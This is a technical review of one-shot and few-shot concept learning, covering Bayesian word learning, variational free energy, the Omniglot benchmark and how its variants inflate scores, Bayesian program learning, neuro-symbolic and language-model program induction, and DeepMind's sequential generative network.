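# One-shot and few-shot generalisation in learning agents: generative models, active inference and their rivals

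## What it means to generalise from one example, and how it is tested

A person who sees one character from an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting, copy it with a plausible sequence of pen strokes, and invent new characters that look like they belong to the same alphabet. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers call this one-shot generalisation, which means handling a new concept or situation correctly after a single example. Few-shot generalisation is the same ability after a handful of examples.

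In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) observed that standard learning algorithms needed tens or hundreds of examples to reach the accuracy people reach with one or a few. They also pointed out that the best image classifiers of the day could label a character but could not redraw it, break it into strokes or invent a related character.

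Researchers have tried four main ways of closing this gap. Some write knowledge of parts and causes into the program. Some train a neural network to produce images and then show it the new example. Some train a network on such a wide range of tasks that it can easily learn another. Others use active inference, a framework in which an agent perceives, learns and acts by minimising a single quantity called free energy. The agent has a probabilistic model of its world, which it extends when it meets something new and later simplifies. Scores from the four approaches are hard to compare, largely because researchers use both "new" and "learn" to mean several different things.

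### What counts as new

The number in "one-shot" counts only examples of the new thing. In zero-shot generalisation, the system gets no examples and uses other information instead, usually a description. For example, someone who knows horses and has read that a zebra looks like a striped horse can name a zebra the first time they see one.

A test case can be new in three ways. It may be a new instance of a known category, such as the letter A in a stranger's handwriting, which ordinary classifiers deal with routinely. It may belong to a new category, such as a letter from a script the system has never met. Or it may be a novel configuration of familiar parts, features or goals, such as a known building with the usual door locked, so that the old route no longer works.

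Hlynsson, Escalante-B. and Wiskott (2019), in *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods*, tested generalisation to new instances separately from generalisation to new categories. They trained image-recognition programs on between 128 and 1,536 drawings of handwritten characters from a few alphabets. They then gave each program sixteen characters at a time and had it match each one to a second drawing of the same character, by turning every drawing into a list of features and choosing the nearest list. In the easiest condition, the drawings came from the training set. In the next, they were new drawings of characters from the training set, and in the hardest, they were characters from alphabets left out of training. Only the hardest condition tests new categories, so a good score on new drawings of familiar characters is not evidence that a program can generalise to new ones.

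Whether something is a new category or a new configuration of familiar parts depends on what the system already represents. An unknown Balinese letter is a new category to a program that compares whole images, but a program with a library of pen strokes can treat it as a new arrangement of strokes it already has, which is a much easier problem. So when a system is reported to have handled a novel concept, it is worth checking whether the parts were novel too.

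### What may change inside the system

If a system handles a new thing well after seeing one example, it must hold the information from that example in one of three places inside it.

In one-shot inference, the system infers the hidden causes of the example (which strokes, in what order, at what slant) without changing any of its learned parameters, the numbers set by training. Only its inferred state changes, so once the example is removed, the system is the same as before.

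A system may instead save to memory the image, a link between the image and a label, or a mapping from a familiar pattern onto new surroundings, as when a shopper in an unfamiliar supermarket works out which aisle corresponds to the bread aisle in their usual one. The mechanism that reads the memory stays the same, but what was saved can remain available after the example is gone.

One-shot learning, unlike inference, changes the model itself, which gains new parameters, counts or components after a single example. Rezende, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) drew this distinction in *One-Shot Generalization in Deep Generative Models* to describe a limit of their own network.

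Some designs fit these descriptions awkwardly. In *Learning feed-forward one-shot learners* (2016), a network takes the single example as input and outputs the weights for one layer of the classifier used on later images. The classifier has new weights, so in a sense it has learned, but no training happens at test time and the network that produced the weights does not change.

Much of the literature uses "one-shot learning" for all of this, which obscures a practical difference. If the character comes up again a week later and the example is no longer available, a system that only inferred from the example has retained nothing about the character.

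### Background training

One-shot learning always depends on earlier experience. Hlynsson and colleagues give the example of a puffin, which most people can identify after seeing a single picture. People can do this because they mentally note that it is a small black and white bird with orange feet and a colourful beak, and they can make that note only because they already have a useful way of describing birds. An untrained program has only the pixel values, with nothing to indicate which of them matter.

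The earlier experience is usually called background training, and for machines it is often enormous. In *The Omniglot challenge*, a review of the three years after their original paper, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) complained that most new methods tried to learn everything from images alone, whereas "People never learn anything from scratch in this way". Since people have plenty of prior knowledge, this remark justifies giving a machine some in advance. It also means that a one-shot score is almost uninterpretable until its author states what the system had seen or been given beforehand.

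### Why a single example can be enough

Earlier experience fits naturally into probability theory. A generative model describes how hidden causes, called latent variables, produce observations. These variables are absent from the data, so the system has to infer them. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, illustrate the idea with a graphics program that draws a single bear. Its settings are the type of bear (real or teddy), its size (real bears tend to be large and teddies small) and its distance from the camera. The program turns these settings into a picture. A viewer has to do the reverse and infer the type, size and distance from the picture, even though a small brown shape might be a teddy close by or a real bear far away.

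A discriminative model learns a direct mapping from the picture to the answer, without modelling what caused the picture. It can be fast and accurate, but a mapping from characters to labels cannot be used to draw a character, which is one reason generative models are so common in this field.

Bayes' rule is the standard way of reasoning back from observations to causes. For a hypothesis $h$ and a set of examples $X$,

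$$p(h\mid X)=\frac{p(X\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(X\mid h')\,p(h')}$$

The prior $p(h)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before any example is seen. The likelihood $p(X\mid h)$ is the probability of these examples if the hypothesis is true. The result, $p(h\mid X)$, is the posterior. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a child sees a dalmatian and hears someone call it a "fep". The word could mean dalmatians, dogs or animals, and the child's world contains 10 dalmatians, 100 dogs and 1,000 animals. The three meanings have prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, with "dogs" the highest because new nouns often name kinds at that middle level. If the speaker picked the example at random from everything the word covers, the chance of picking this dalmatian is 1 in 10 if "fep" means dalmatians, 1 in 100 if it means dogs and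 1 in 1,000 if it means animals.

| Meaning of "fep" | Members | Prior | Prior × likelihood (one dalmatian) | Posterior after one | Posterior after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.994 |
| Dogs | 100 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| Animals | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.000003 |

One dalmatian as an example raises the probability that "fep" means "dalmatians" from 0.1 to 0.61. Each further dalmatian multiplies the odds of "dalmatians" over "dogs" by ten, so after three examples the probability of "dalmatians" is about 0.99. The child decides whether another object is a fep by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the meanings that include it. The probability that a terrier is a fep is 0.39 after one dalmatian and less than 0.01 after three.

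Seeing more dalmatians called "fep" doesn't rule out "dog" or "animal" as the word's meaning, since every dalmatian is both. But if "fep" meant dog, three dalmatians in a row would be quite a coincidence.

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced this rule in the late 1990s as the size principle, which gives a hypothesis that covers all $n$ examples a likelihood of $(1/\text{size})^n$. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) applied it to how adults and children learn words. In the first experiment, 22 students saw either one or three pictures labelled with a made-up word, then clicked on the other objects in a set of 24 that they thought the word fitted. After one example, they chose 96% of the objects of the same narrow kind (other dalmatians, for instance), 76% of those in the wider everyday kind (other dogs) and 9% of those in the broadest kind (other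 animals). After three examples of the narrow kind, the figures were 95%, 16% and 1%.

The students generalised more broadly than the child in the table, and would mostly have accepted the terrier after one dalmatian. A stronger prior on "dogs", or less extreme sizes, would account for that. The fall from 76% to 16% after two more dalmatians is harder to explain in other ways. A learner who only eliminates hypotheses that conflict with the evidence would have no reason to narrow the word's meaning, because the extra dalmatians fit both "dogs" and "dalmatians". Nor would a learner who tracks correlations, because dog features and dalmatian features have both accompanied the word every time.

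The size principle assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept. If the speaker pointed at the nearest animals, and those were a litter of dalmatians, it is no longer a suspicious coincidence that every example is a dalmatian. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when the experiment made random sampling from the category explicit, but that they did not follow it consistently. The principle is therefore more reliable as an account of how much one example can support than as a description of what people always do.

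The prior matters even more than the likelihood. By considering only three meanings, the child has given zero probability to almost every possible grouping of 1,000 animals, such as all dogs except Labradors, all spotted animals, or this dalmatian plus one horse. Xu and Tenenbaum show that a learner who instead gives every possible set equal prior probability never generalises, because under the size principle the best hypothesis is always the set containing only the examples. To generalise from one example, a learner must already have a short list of candidate hypotheses, or something equivalent. Much of the argument over one-shot generalisation is about where that list comes from.

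### Variational free energy

With three hypotheses, the sum in Bayes' rule takes a minute by hand. For an image, the latent variables usually have far too many possible settings, so many generative models work with an approximation. The system keeps a manageable guess $q(z\mid x)$ about the latent variables $z$ given the observation $x$, and adjusts that guess to lower the variational free energy:

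$$F=\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]\;\ge\;-\log p(x)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess has moved from the prior $p(z)$, and so penalises complexity. The second is the log-probability of the observation given the latent variables, averaged over the guess. This average is higher when the guessed causes explain the data better, and because it is subtracted, a better explanation lowers $F$. On the right-hand side, $-\log p(x)$ is the surprise, which measures how improbable the observation is under the model. $F$ never falls below the surprise, and equals it exactly when the guess is the true Bayesian posterior.

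The dalmatian example shows the trade-off between complexity and accuracy. The probability of that one example, averaged over the three meanings, is 0.0163, so its surprise is 4.12 in natural logarithms. A learner who keeps the prior adds no complexity but explains the example poorly, which gives a free energy of 5.07. A learner who becomes completely certain of "dalmatians" explains the example as well as possible but adds a lot of complexity, which gives 4.61. The posterior from the table gives 4.12, the lowest possible value.

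Machine-learning researchers usually maximise the negative of free energy $F$, which they call the evidence lower bound. Rezende and colleagues train their network this way. Free energy also sharpens the distinction between inference and learning. A system that lowers $F$ on a new example by adjusting only the guess $q$ performs one-shot inference. If it also adjusts the model, meaning the prior $p(z)$ or the likelihood $p(x\mid z)$, it is learning.

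### Omniglot

Much of the evidence on one-shot generalisation comes from a single dataset, Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Lake and colleagues took printed characters from an online encyclopedia of writing systems and paid people over the internet to copy them with a mouse or trackpad, as they describe in the supplement to their 2015 paper. Some of the alphabets belong to living or historic languages, such as Hebrew, Korean and Greek, and others come from fiction, including the alien script from the cartoon *Futurama*. Twenty people drew each character. Each image comes with a recording of the movements that drew it, so a system can train on how people draw as well as on the finished images.

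The original split puts 30 alphabets, with 964 characters, into a background set for training and keeps 20 alphabets for evaluation. The split was random, except that the six most common scripts (Latin, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew and Tagalog) had to go into the background set. This makes it more likely that human participants are tested on letters they cannot read.

The Omniglot challenge is to build one model that performs five tasks as well as people do. Given a single image of a new character, the model has to pick out another drawing of it, recover the strokes and their order, and produce new examples. Given a few characters from a new alphabet, it has to invent more in the same style. It also has to invent characters with no alphabet to imitate. For the drawing tasks, Lake and colleagues used "visual Turing tests", in which judges see human and machine work side by side and try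 to identify the machine's. If the judges are right 50% of the time, they cannot tell the difference.

Most later work used only the first task, in the form of 20-way one-shot classification. The participant, human or machine, sees one image of a new character and must find the same character among twenty images from the same alphabet, all drawn by one other person. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) describes the full procedure. Each run tests twenty characters in turn, and there are twenty runs across ten evaluation alphabets, for 400 choices in all.

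Random guessing gets 95% of answers wrong. The 40 people whom Lake and colleagues tested got 4.5% wrong, and probably could have done better, since they answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy. A simple program that centres two images and measures the distance between their inked shapes, with no learning, got 38.8% wrong. Since this program gets about six in ten right, a system that scores 70% is only a little better than comparing shapes directly.

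### Holding out characters or whole alphabets

Researchers have since altered the test, mostly in ways that make it easier. One common change is to split the characters without regard to alphabet. *Learning to Learn with Indispensable Connections* (2023) does this, using 1,200 characters for training and 423 for testing. The test characters are new, but the system may well have trained on others from the same alphabet, with the same loops, hooks and proportions. Rezende and colleagues ran a version of this test, leaving three characters from each alphabet out of training, and called it a weak test of one-shot generalisation. Their strong test uses the original split, which leaves entire alphabets out of training.

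The original test takes all twenty candidates from one alphabet, but another version, called between-alphabet, takes them from several. This makes the task easier, because a Greek letter is easier to tell from a Korean one than from another Greek letter. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017) reports results on both versions and describes the between-alphabet one as much simpler. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), most published research on Omniglot classification uses that simpler version.

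Many experimenters also enlarge the background set by rotating each character in steps of 90 degrees and counting each rotation as a new character. To see how much these choices matter, Lake and colleagues retrained a well-known method, the prototypical network, on the original test and compared its score with the published one. The network turns each image into a point in a feature space and assigns a new image to the category whose example lies nearest.

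| Background set | Candidates at test | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 alphabets, 146 characters | Same alphabet | 30.1% |
| 30 alphabets, 964 characters | Same alphabet | 13.7% |
| 30 alphabets, 3,856 characters with rotations | Same alphabet | 6.0% |
| 40 alphabets, 4,800 characters with rotations | Different alphabets | 4.0% |

Every row shows the same method on a one-shot task. Adding rotated characters cuts the errors by more than half. Drawing the candidates from different alphabets and training on ten more alphabets cuts the remaining errors by another third. The resulting error rate of 4.0% is close to the 4.5% for people, but people took the harder test, on which the same method has an error rate of 13.7%.

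The figure in the top row is the average for two small background sets. Lake and colleagues promote these sets as closer to human experience, since most people learn to read and write only one or a few alphabets. That seems fair as an estimate of how many letters a person knows, but it leaves out years of looking at other things. They partly concede this, saying that randomly stretching and shifting the training images could arguably stand in for what the human visual system already does. They are less willing to accept the rotated characters, which give a network thousands of extra letters to train on that human readers never had.

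## The case for building in parts and causes: Bayesian program learning

Lake and colleagues base their short list of candidate hypotheses on how people write. Someone drew each character with a pen, so the candidates are the pen movements that could have produced it, and a person would be likely to make only a few of those.

Bayesian program learning, a 2015 model, represents a character as a small program. The program is a list of drawing instructions with some randomness, so each run gives a slightly different drawing. Once the system has a program for a character, it can recognise another drawing by checking whether the program could have produced it. It can make a new example by running the program again, and it can read the strokes and their order from the instructions. It can also invent a character by combining familiar pieces into a new program. On this view, people learn so much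 from one example because they work out how to make the thing.

### What a character program contains

The smallest piece is a sub-stroke, a simple movement between two brief pauses of the pen. One or more sub-strokes form a stroke, which lasts from when the pen is put down until it is lifted. A relation specifies whether each stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of earlier strokes. A capital T, for example, could be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that begins along the first.

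The program describes the character type, meaning whatever all drawings of a T have in common. A single drawing of it is a token. If a type $\psi$ has $\kappa$ strokes $S_1,\dots,S_\kappa$ with relations $R_1,\dots,R_\kappa$, its prior probability is

$$P(\psi)=P(\kappa)\prod_{i=1}^{\kappa}P(S_i)\,P(R_i\mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$$

To make a token $\theta$, the model keeps the relations and adds noise to the shape and size of each sub-stroke. It then shifts and rescales the whole drawing slightly and lays ink along the pen's path to give a black-and-white image $I$. For $M$ drawings of the same character, the joint probability is

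$$P(\psi,\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(M)},I^{(1)},\dots,I^{(M)})=P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(I^{(m)}\mid\theta^{(m)})\,P(\theta^{(m)}\mid\psi)$$

The three factors measure how plausible the character is, how well each pen path accounts for its image, and how much each drawing differs from the type. Every drawing depends on the same $\psi$, so one drawing carries information about the others.

### What the model learns beforehand

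The designers wrote this structure by hand and estimated its parameters from the 30 background alphabets. According to the supplement by Lake and colleagues, they cut the pen recordings at the pauses, which gave about 55,000 sub-strokes, and grouped these by shape and size into 1,250 basic movements. They counted how often one movement follows another and where on the page strokes begin (mostly the top left). They also estimated how common each relation between strokes is. Half of all strokes begin along an earlier one, and about a third begin independently.

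The model also needs an estimate of how much drawings of the same character vary, which a single drawing cannot provide. To get this estimate, Lake and colleagues fitted programs to background characters, refitted them to other people's drawings of the same characters, and measured how much the sub-strokes changed. The model applies this typical variation to every new character.

### From one image to a program, and back

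The system first thins the ink in a new image to lines one pixel wide and marks their ends and junctions. An imaginary pen then takes random walks over these lines until it has covered them all. At a junction, the probability of each move is proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\,\text{angle})$, where the angle is the size of the turn. Lifting the pen counts as a 45-degree turn.

If the pen reaches the centre of a plus sign from above and $\lambda$ is 0.05 per degree, it goes straight on nearly nine times in ten and turns left or right about one time in fifty. Most walks therefore produce a vertical and a horizontal stroke, though a few produce two bent strokes that touch at the corner. The system generates up to 150 such walks, divides them into sub-strokes, scores them by their probability under the model, and adjusts the best few to fit the ink more closely.

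To classify an image, the model refits the example's five best programs to the test image, allowing the pen path to bend within the normal range of variation. The score is the log-probability of the test image given the example. In one case that Lake and colleagues illustrate, the matching image scored −646 and two images of other characters scored −1,276 and −1,794. The final classification rule also fits programs for the test image to the example.

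To draw a new example, the system picks one of its ten best programs and runs it with fresh noise. Small differences between programs lead to enormous differences in probability, so sampling by probability would have picked the top program almost every time. Lake and colleagues corrected this manually by weighting the programs by rank (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), which gives the best one about a third of the draws.

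None of the learned quantities change during these steps, so what the 2015 paper calls learning is one-shot inference. The system can save the inferred program, but the model that inferred it stays the same. An extension for inventing characters in the style of an alphabet does change, because it stores the strokes it finds in the example characters and counts how often each occurs. After $J$ strokes, the next is a copy of a stored one with probability $J/(J+\alpha)$ and otherwise new, so a larger $\alpha$ makes new strokes more likely.

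### The 2015 experiments

On the original 20-way test, the program model got 3.3% of answers wrong, compared with 4.5% for people. Lake and colleagues pretrained two neural baselines on the same background images. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition, got 13.5% wrong. A hierarchical deep model, which has a library of reusable image features but no strokes, got 34.8% wrong. A network trained to judge whether two images show the same character had the best neural result at the time, with 8.0% wrong.

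Later networks have beaten the program model's 3.3% error rate. Lake and colleagues' 2019 review lists 1.5% for the attentive recurrent comparator, which trained on four times as many characters, plus distorted copies, and can only classify. The program model's low error rate is therefore less impressive than how little training it needs. When it trained on five background alphabets instead of 30, its error rate was 4.3% with one set of alphabets and 4.0% with another, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0% and 22.3%.

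The team tested the model's drawings with a visual Turing test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had already run one on an earlier model in 2013, in *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*. In the 2015 version, nine people and the program each drew a new example of a character from one image. Each judge made 49 comparisons. The researchers matched the sizes of the drawings and redrew both sets in the same digital ink, so that judges had to rely on their shapes.

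Judges picked the machine's set 52% of the time, and only three of 48 did reliably better than chance. The researchers also tested versions of the model with something removed, to find out which components mattered. One allowed three times the normal variation between drawings. Another had no learned preferences about the shape, size, position or attachment of strokes. A third had to draw the whole character as a single line.

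| Test | Full model | Excess variation | No stroke preferences | Single line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (errors) | 3.3% | 11.0% | 3.5% | 14.0% |
| New examples (judges correct) | 52% | 80% | 54% | 65% |
| New characters in an alphabet's style (judges correct) | 49% | – | 69% | – |
| New characters, no alphabet (judges correct) | 51% | – | 64% | 68% |

Information about which strokes are common hardly helps the model recognise or redraw a character, because the image shows which strokes to use. It matters a good deal when the model invents a character, because there is no image to follow. The model did worse in every test where the researchers removed the division of characters into parts.

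Some of the scores near 50% are weaker evidence than they look. In the alphabet-style test, eight of 35 judges did reliably better than chance and ten did reliably worse. The second group could evidently tell the two sets apart but mistook which was human. When the researchers deliberately assigned the machine's characters to the wrong alphabets, judges still scored 49%, so the test measured whether the characters looked plausible and gave little evidence about style. The human participants also had only three seconds to draw each invented character, a limit meant to stop them from making complicated designs that judges would recognise as human.

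Judges were better at spotting the machine when they watched films of the drawing process. Their accuracy was 59%, and it rose to 71% when the model drew its strokes in random order and direction. The model has therefore captured some, but not all, of how people move a pen.

### Neural networks inside the drawing process

When the 2015 model invented characters from its prior, judges identified them as machine-made 57% of the time. An extension that reuses stored strokes lowered this to 51%. The likely reason for the higher figure is that the formula for $P(\psi)$ treats each stroke as independent of the others except in where it begins, while a real character's strokes usually suit one another.

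In *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models*, Feinman and Lake (2020) kept the sequence of strokes but let each stroke depend on the drawing so far. One neural network takes the current canvas and predicts where the next stroke will begin. A second predicts its path, an ordinary drawing routine adds the ink, and a third network determines whether to stop.

They compared this hybrid with a network that also worked stroke by stroke but had no canvas. On ten held-out alphabets, the hybrid predicted people's drawings better, with an average loss of 19.51 against 20.16. It also did better in all three smaller tests on unfamiliar alphabets. When the test characters came from familiar alphabets, the network without a canvas did slightly better in two of the three tests. This would fit with built-in structure helping most when new material differs most from the training material.

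*Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) presents the full version, called a generative neuro-symbolic model, which adds variation between drawings and a way to infer strokes from an image. The model also infers programs with its learned parameters fixed. Its classification error was 5.7%, higher than the original's 3.3% but lower than the 7.3% of the next-best model with the same background training.

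The new model's gains are in drawing. It invents characters by sampling directly from its prior, with no store of reused strokes, and these characters have more of the structure of real ones than the 2015 model's do. It also represents uncertainty better. When people had drawn a complicated character in several ways, the new model proposed several ways of dividing the character into strokes, while the 2015 model gave the same division for all nine images.

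The new model has no explicit rules for attaching strokes, and some of its drawings have sloppy joins. It can also fail to match two drawings of the same character if they need different numbers of strokes. Feinman and Lake left visual Turing tests for future work, so the evidence that its drawings would pass for human comes from looking at samples.

### Recorded strokes and hand-made structure

Both models train on recordings of people drawing. Most things people learn from one example come with no such recording. The designers also had to decide in advance that characters consist of strokes drawn by a pen. A sceptic could fairly say that the designers had solved much of the problem before training began.

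The recordings matter less than the division into strokes. The 2015 model classified almost as well without its learned stroke preferences, which come largely from the recordings, but much worse without separate strokes. *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2022) introduced DooD, a system that uses no recordings and learns from images alone by maximising the evidence lower bound. At each step, DooD compares the target with what it has drawn so far, chooses a region where ink is missing, and fits a smooth curve there.

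After training only on handwritten digits, DooD could redraw Japanese characters, doodles and Omniglot characters. Liang and colleagues report that it matched the state of the art on the three Omniglot tasks they attempted. When they replaced its curve-drawing routine with a general-purpose neural network, the strokes became blurry, some went missing, and one Omniglot character came out as a 9. So a machine can discover strokes without examples of people drawing, but DooD needed a built-in routine for drawing curves to do so.

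Lake and colleagues defend such structure by arguing that people also bring knowledge of causes to a new character. They call these assumptions "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from a few alphabets. This is a good defence for handwriting, since most adults have spent years using a pen, but it is harder to extend to concepts whose causes nobody can specify. Feinman and Lake accept this and suggest using more general neural networks where the causal process is unclear.

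Even for handwriting, the hand-designed structure is incomplete. Lake and colleagues note that their model has no explicit knowledge of symmetry, parallel lines, or optional parts such as the bar some people put through a 7.

### Doing without background training

In *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, Zou and Kurtz (2024) question whether prior learning is necessary. They point out that the argument for it rests largely on the program model being the only one to succeed across the Omniglot tasks. Their own system uses no background alphabets, stroke recordings or model of a pen.

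The system treats the ink in an image as a scatter of points and covers them with ten overlapping, roughly elliptical Gaussian clouds. Sampling new points from the clouds produces a fuller version of the character, called the "prototype". To compare two characters, the system counts the points in their prototypes that match and subtracts a penalty for those that do not.

For drawing, it makes 500 prototypes from each example and trains a small neural generative model on them. It then samples from the network and thins the result to lines. This training happens at test time, on the new example itself, so it is one-shot learning in the strict sense, unlike the program model's inference.

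The system got 71.0% of answers right on 20-way classification within an alphabet, compared with 96.7% for the program model. The simple distance measure that Zou and Kurtz use for comparison is a very weak baseline, at 8.9%. The untrained shape comparison that Lake and colleagues used in 2015 got about 61%, so the clouds seem to add roughly ten percentage points.

The drawings are a stronger challenge. Twenty judges identified the machine's drawings 52% of the time when it invented characters in an alphabet's style and 47.5% of the time when it had no particular alphabet to follow. For new examples of a given character, they were right 57.5% of the time, which is above chance (p = 0.04). The system works from a single example only in this last task, and the program model did better on it, with judges right 52% of the time.

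With 20 judges and ten comparisons per task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, it is good evidence that a system can make fairly convincing characters without using knowledge of how people write. It provides no such evidence for recognition, where the gap is large, or for recovering stroke order, which Zou and Kurtz set aside as less central to the challenge. They also acknowledge that their system has built-in assumptions about shape and similarity, and they tuned two of its settings on a separate set of characters.

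### Language models that write the programs

A library of pen strokes does not help a model learn a concept such as "square numbers above 20". Language models trained on text and code can generate candidate programs for a much wider range of concepts, and researchers have begun to use them in place of a hand-made library.

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, including Tenenbaum, have a language model propose each hypothesis both as a plain description and as a Python program. The prior favours short descriptions, and the likelihood depends on whether the program's output matches the examples. As examples arrive, the system reweights its hypotheses and has the language model revise some of them. The language model's weights stay fixed.

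In one test, people had to work out rules for turning one list of numbers into another from a series of examples. There were 250 rules in all. An earlier program-search model considered up to 500,000 proposals. The system used only five at a time, a more plausible number for a person to consider, and better predicted which rules people would find hard.

The system also reproduced a human mistake. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick with it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on "multiples of three" and ignore the 31. A learner that weighed every hypothesis exactly would reach the same answer in either order, but one that tracks only a few can discard the right one early.

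This approach partly addresses the complaint about hand-made structure, but it needs far more background training. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing now generates the short list of hypotheses, so the approach's success does not show that experience with a few alphabets would be enough.

A good match with human answers does not prove that people think in programs. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) found that language models alone matched people's behaviour at least as well as Bayesian models built on program-like rules. The two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules people infer, so the language models were probably not just carrying out the Bayesian method. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that language models alone did poorly on their list problems, so the result may depend on the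 task.

Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs, so a learner with a good supply of candidates must still choose between them. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) addresses this by choosing further inputs and requesting the correct outputs. On CodeARC, a test of recovering hidden programs, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model alone and required up to 10.5 fewer examples.

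Some of this work has returned to images. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to find objects and properties in a few labelled pictures, then searches for a program that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Mathematics* (2025), which is closer to handwriting, describes a model trained to turn images of pictographic characters into programs that draw them with curves.

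General-purpose models can also write drawing programs without special training. In *Coding the Visual World* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 received a picture of a handwritten page and wrote code that simulated individual brush strokes. The resulting page matched the style of the handwriting, but its symbols were meaningless. This is something like inventing characters for an alphabet. Making a new example of a given character is a stricter task, because the strokes have to vary while the character stays the same.

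## The case for neural generative models that are shown the example

Bayesian program learning depends on its designers' knowledge of how people make characters. In 2016, Rezende and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to show that a machine could generalise from one example without that knowledge. Their paper was a direct reply to Lake and colleagues, who had described one-shot generalisation as a challenge for neural networks.

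The DeepMind network has no built-in representation of pens, strokes or alphabets, and it trains on finished images, not recordings of people drawing. The only assumption in its design is that images have a spatial layout, so the same shape can appear at a different position, size or angle. At test, the network receives one drawing of an unfamiliar character as an extra input, called the context, and produces more drawings of that character. Its knowledge of how much drawings of a character usually differ is contained in its weights, whereas the program model has an explicit estimate of this variation.

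### Drawing in steps

The network builds an image over 20 to 80 steps, as did DRAW, the earlier network it extends. Each step $t$ begins with a latent variable $z_t$, four random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

An attention window then reads part of the example $x'$. The window is a small grid that the network can move, stretch and rotate, so a small hook in one corner and a large hook in the middle can look the same once they are inside it. The network combines this reading, $v_t$, with the random numbers to update its recurrent state $h_t$, a list of 400 numbers that carries information from one step to the next. From this state it produces a ten-by-ten patch and adds it to a canvas $c_t$, using a second movable window to set the patch's position, size and angle. In symbols,

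$$v_t=f_v(h_{t-1},x'),\qquad h_t=f_h(h_{t-1},z_t,v_t),\qquad c_t=c_{t-1}+f_w(h_t)$$

After the last step, an output layer converts the canvas into a probability of ink at every pixel. In another version, a small recurrent network processes the whole canvas after each addition, so later steps can revise earlier ones.

To train the network, the researchers need to know which random numbers could have produced a given image. A set of inference layers supplies a guess. These layers look at the target image $x$ through their own attention window and propose a distribution for each $z_t$ that depends on the earlier ones. The variational free energy then has one complexity penalty for each step:

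$$F=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z_t\mid z_{<t},x)\,\|\,p(z_t)\right]-\log p(x\mid z_{1:T},x')\right]$$

Each distribution in the sum is a simple bell curve, but each one depends on the steps before it, so the whole sequence can represent several quite different explanations of the same image. When Rezende and colleagues trained the network on handwritten digits, the penalties shrank towards the end of the sequence, so the last steps contributed little.

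### Why the network does not just copy

The network could in principle use its windows to copy the example onto the canvas, but its training discourages this. Rezende and colleagues explain in their response to peer reviewers, published by the machine-learning conference ICML, that they trained the network on random pairs of images. To teach it to redraw characters, they used one drawing as the example and a different drawing of the same character as the target.

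Suppose the two drawings differ in 100 of their 2,704 pixels, and the network predicts an exact copy with 99% confidence in each pixel. The 100 wrong pixels add about 461 to the negative log-probability, in natural logarithms, and the correct ones add about 26, for a total of about 487. A version of the network that saw no example averaged about 142 on new Omniglot drawings, so a confident copy would score much worse than ignoring the example.

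The network does better if it takes from the example whatever two drawings of a character tend to share and leaves the rest to the latent variables $z$. Using $z$ to encode a shape already visible in the example would add complexity without improving accuracy. At test there is no target, so the network samples $z$ from the prior. Each sample gives a drawing that differs from the example in a way that paired drawings often differed in training.

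### Leaving out characters, then alphabets

The DeepMind team also trained versions of the network on faces and house numbers, but only to generate images without being shown an example. All the evidence that it generalises from one example comes from Omniglot.

The researchers held out three characters from each alphabet, 150 in all, for the weak test and whole alphabets for the strong test. Besides the original split of 30 alphabets for training and 20 for testing, they tried splits of 40 and 10 and of 45 and 5 to see how much the extra training data would help. The network produced recognisable variations of the new characters in both tests.

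Likelihoods were less encouraging. With 45 training alphabets, the network assigned about as much probability to held-out images as to training images, but with 30 or 40 it assigned the held-out images much less. This gap is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network had learned peculiarities of its training images that did not carry over to new ones. Rezende and colleagues point out that the networks trained on fewer alphabets still produced drawings that resembled the unfamiliar characters, but they name data efficiency as an important challenge for models like theirs.

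This is a serious weakness in a reply to Lake and colleagues, whose program model made only slightly more classification errors when trained on five alphabets instead of 30. The DeepMind network was trained for about 800,000 updates on 24 images each, which would be roughly a thousand passes through the 19,280 drawings in the original background set. Training took four to six days on four graphics processors.

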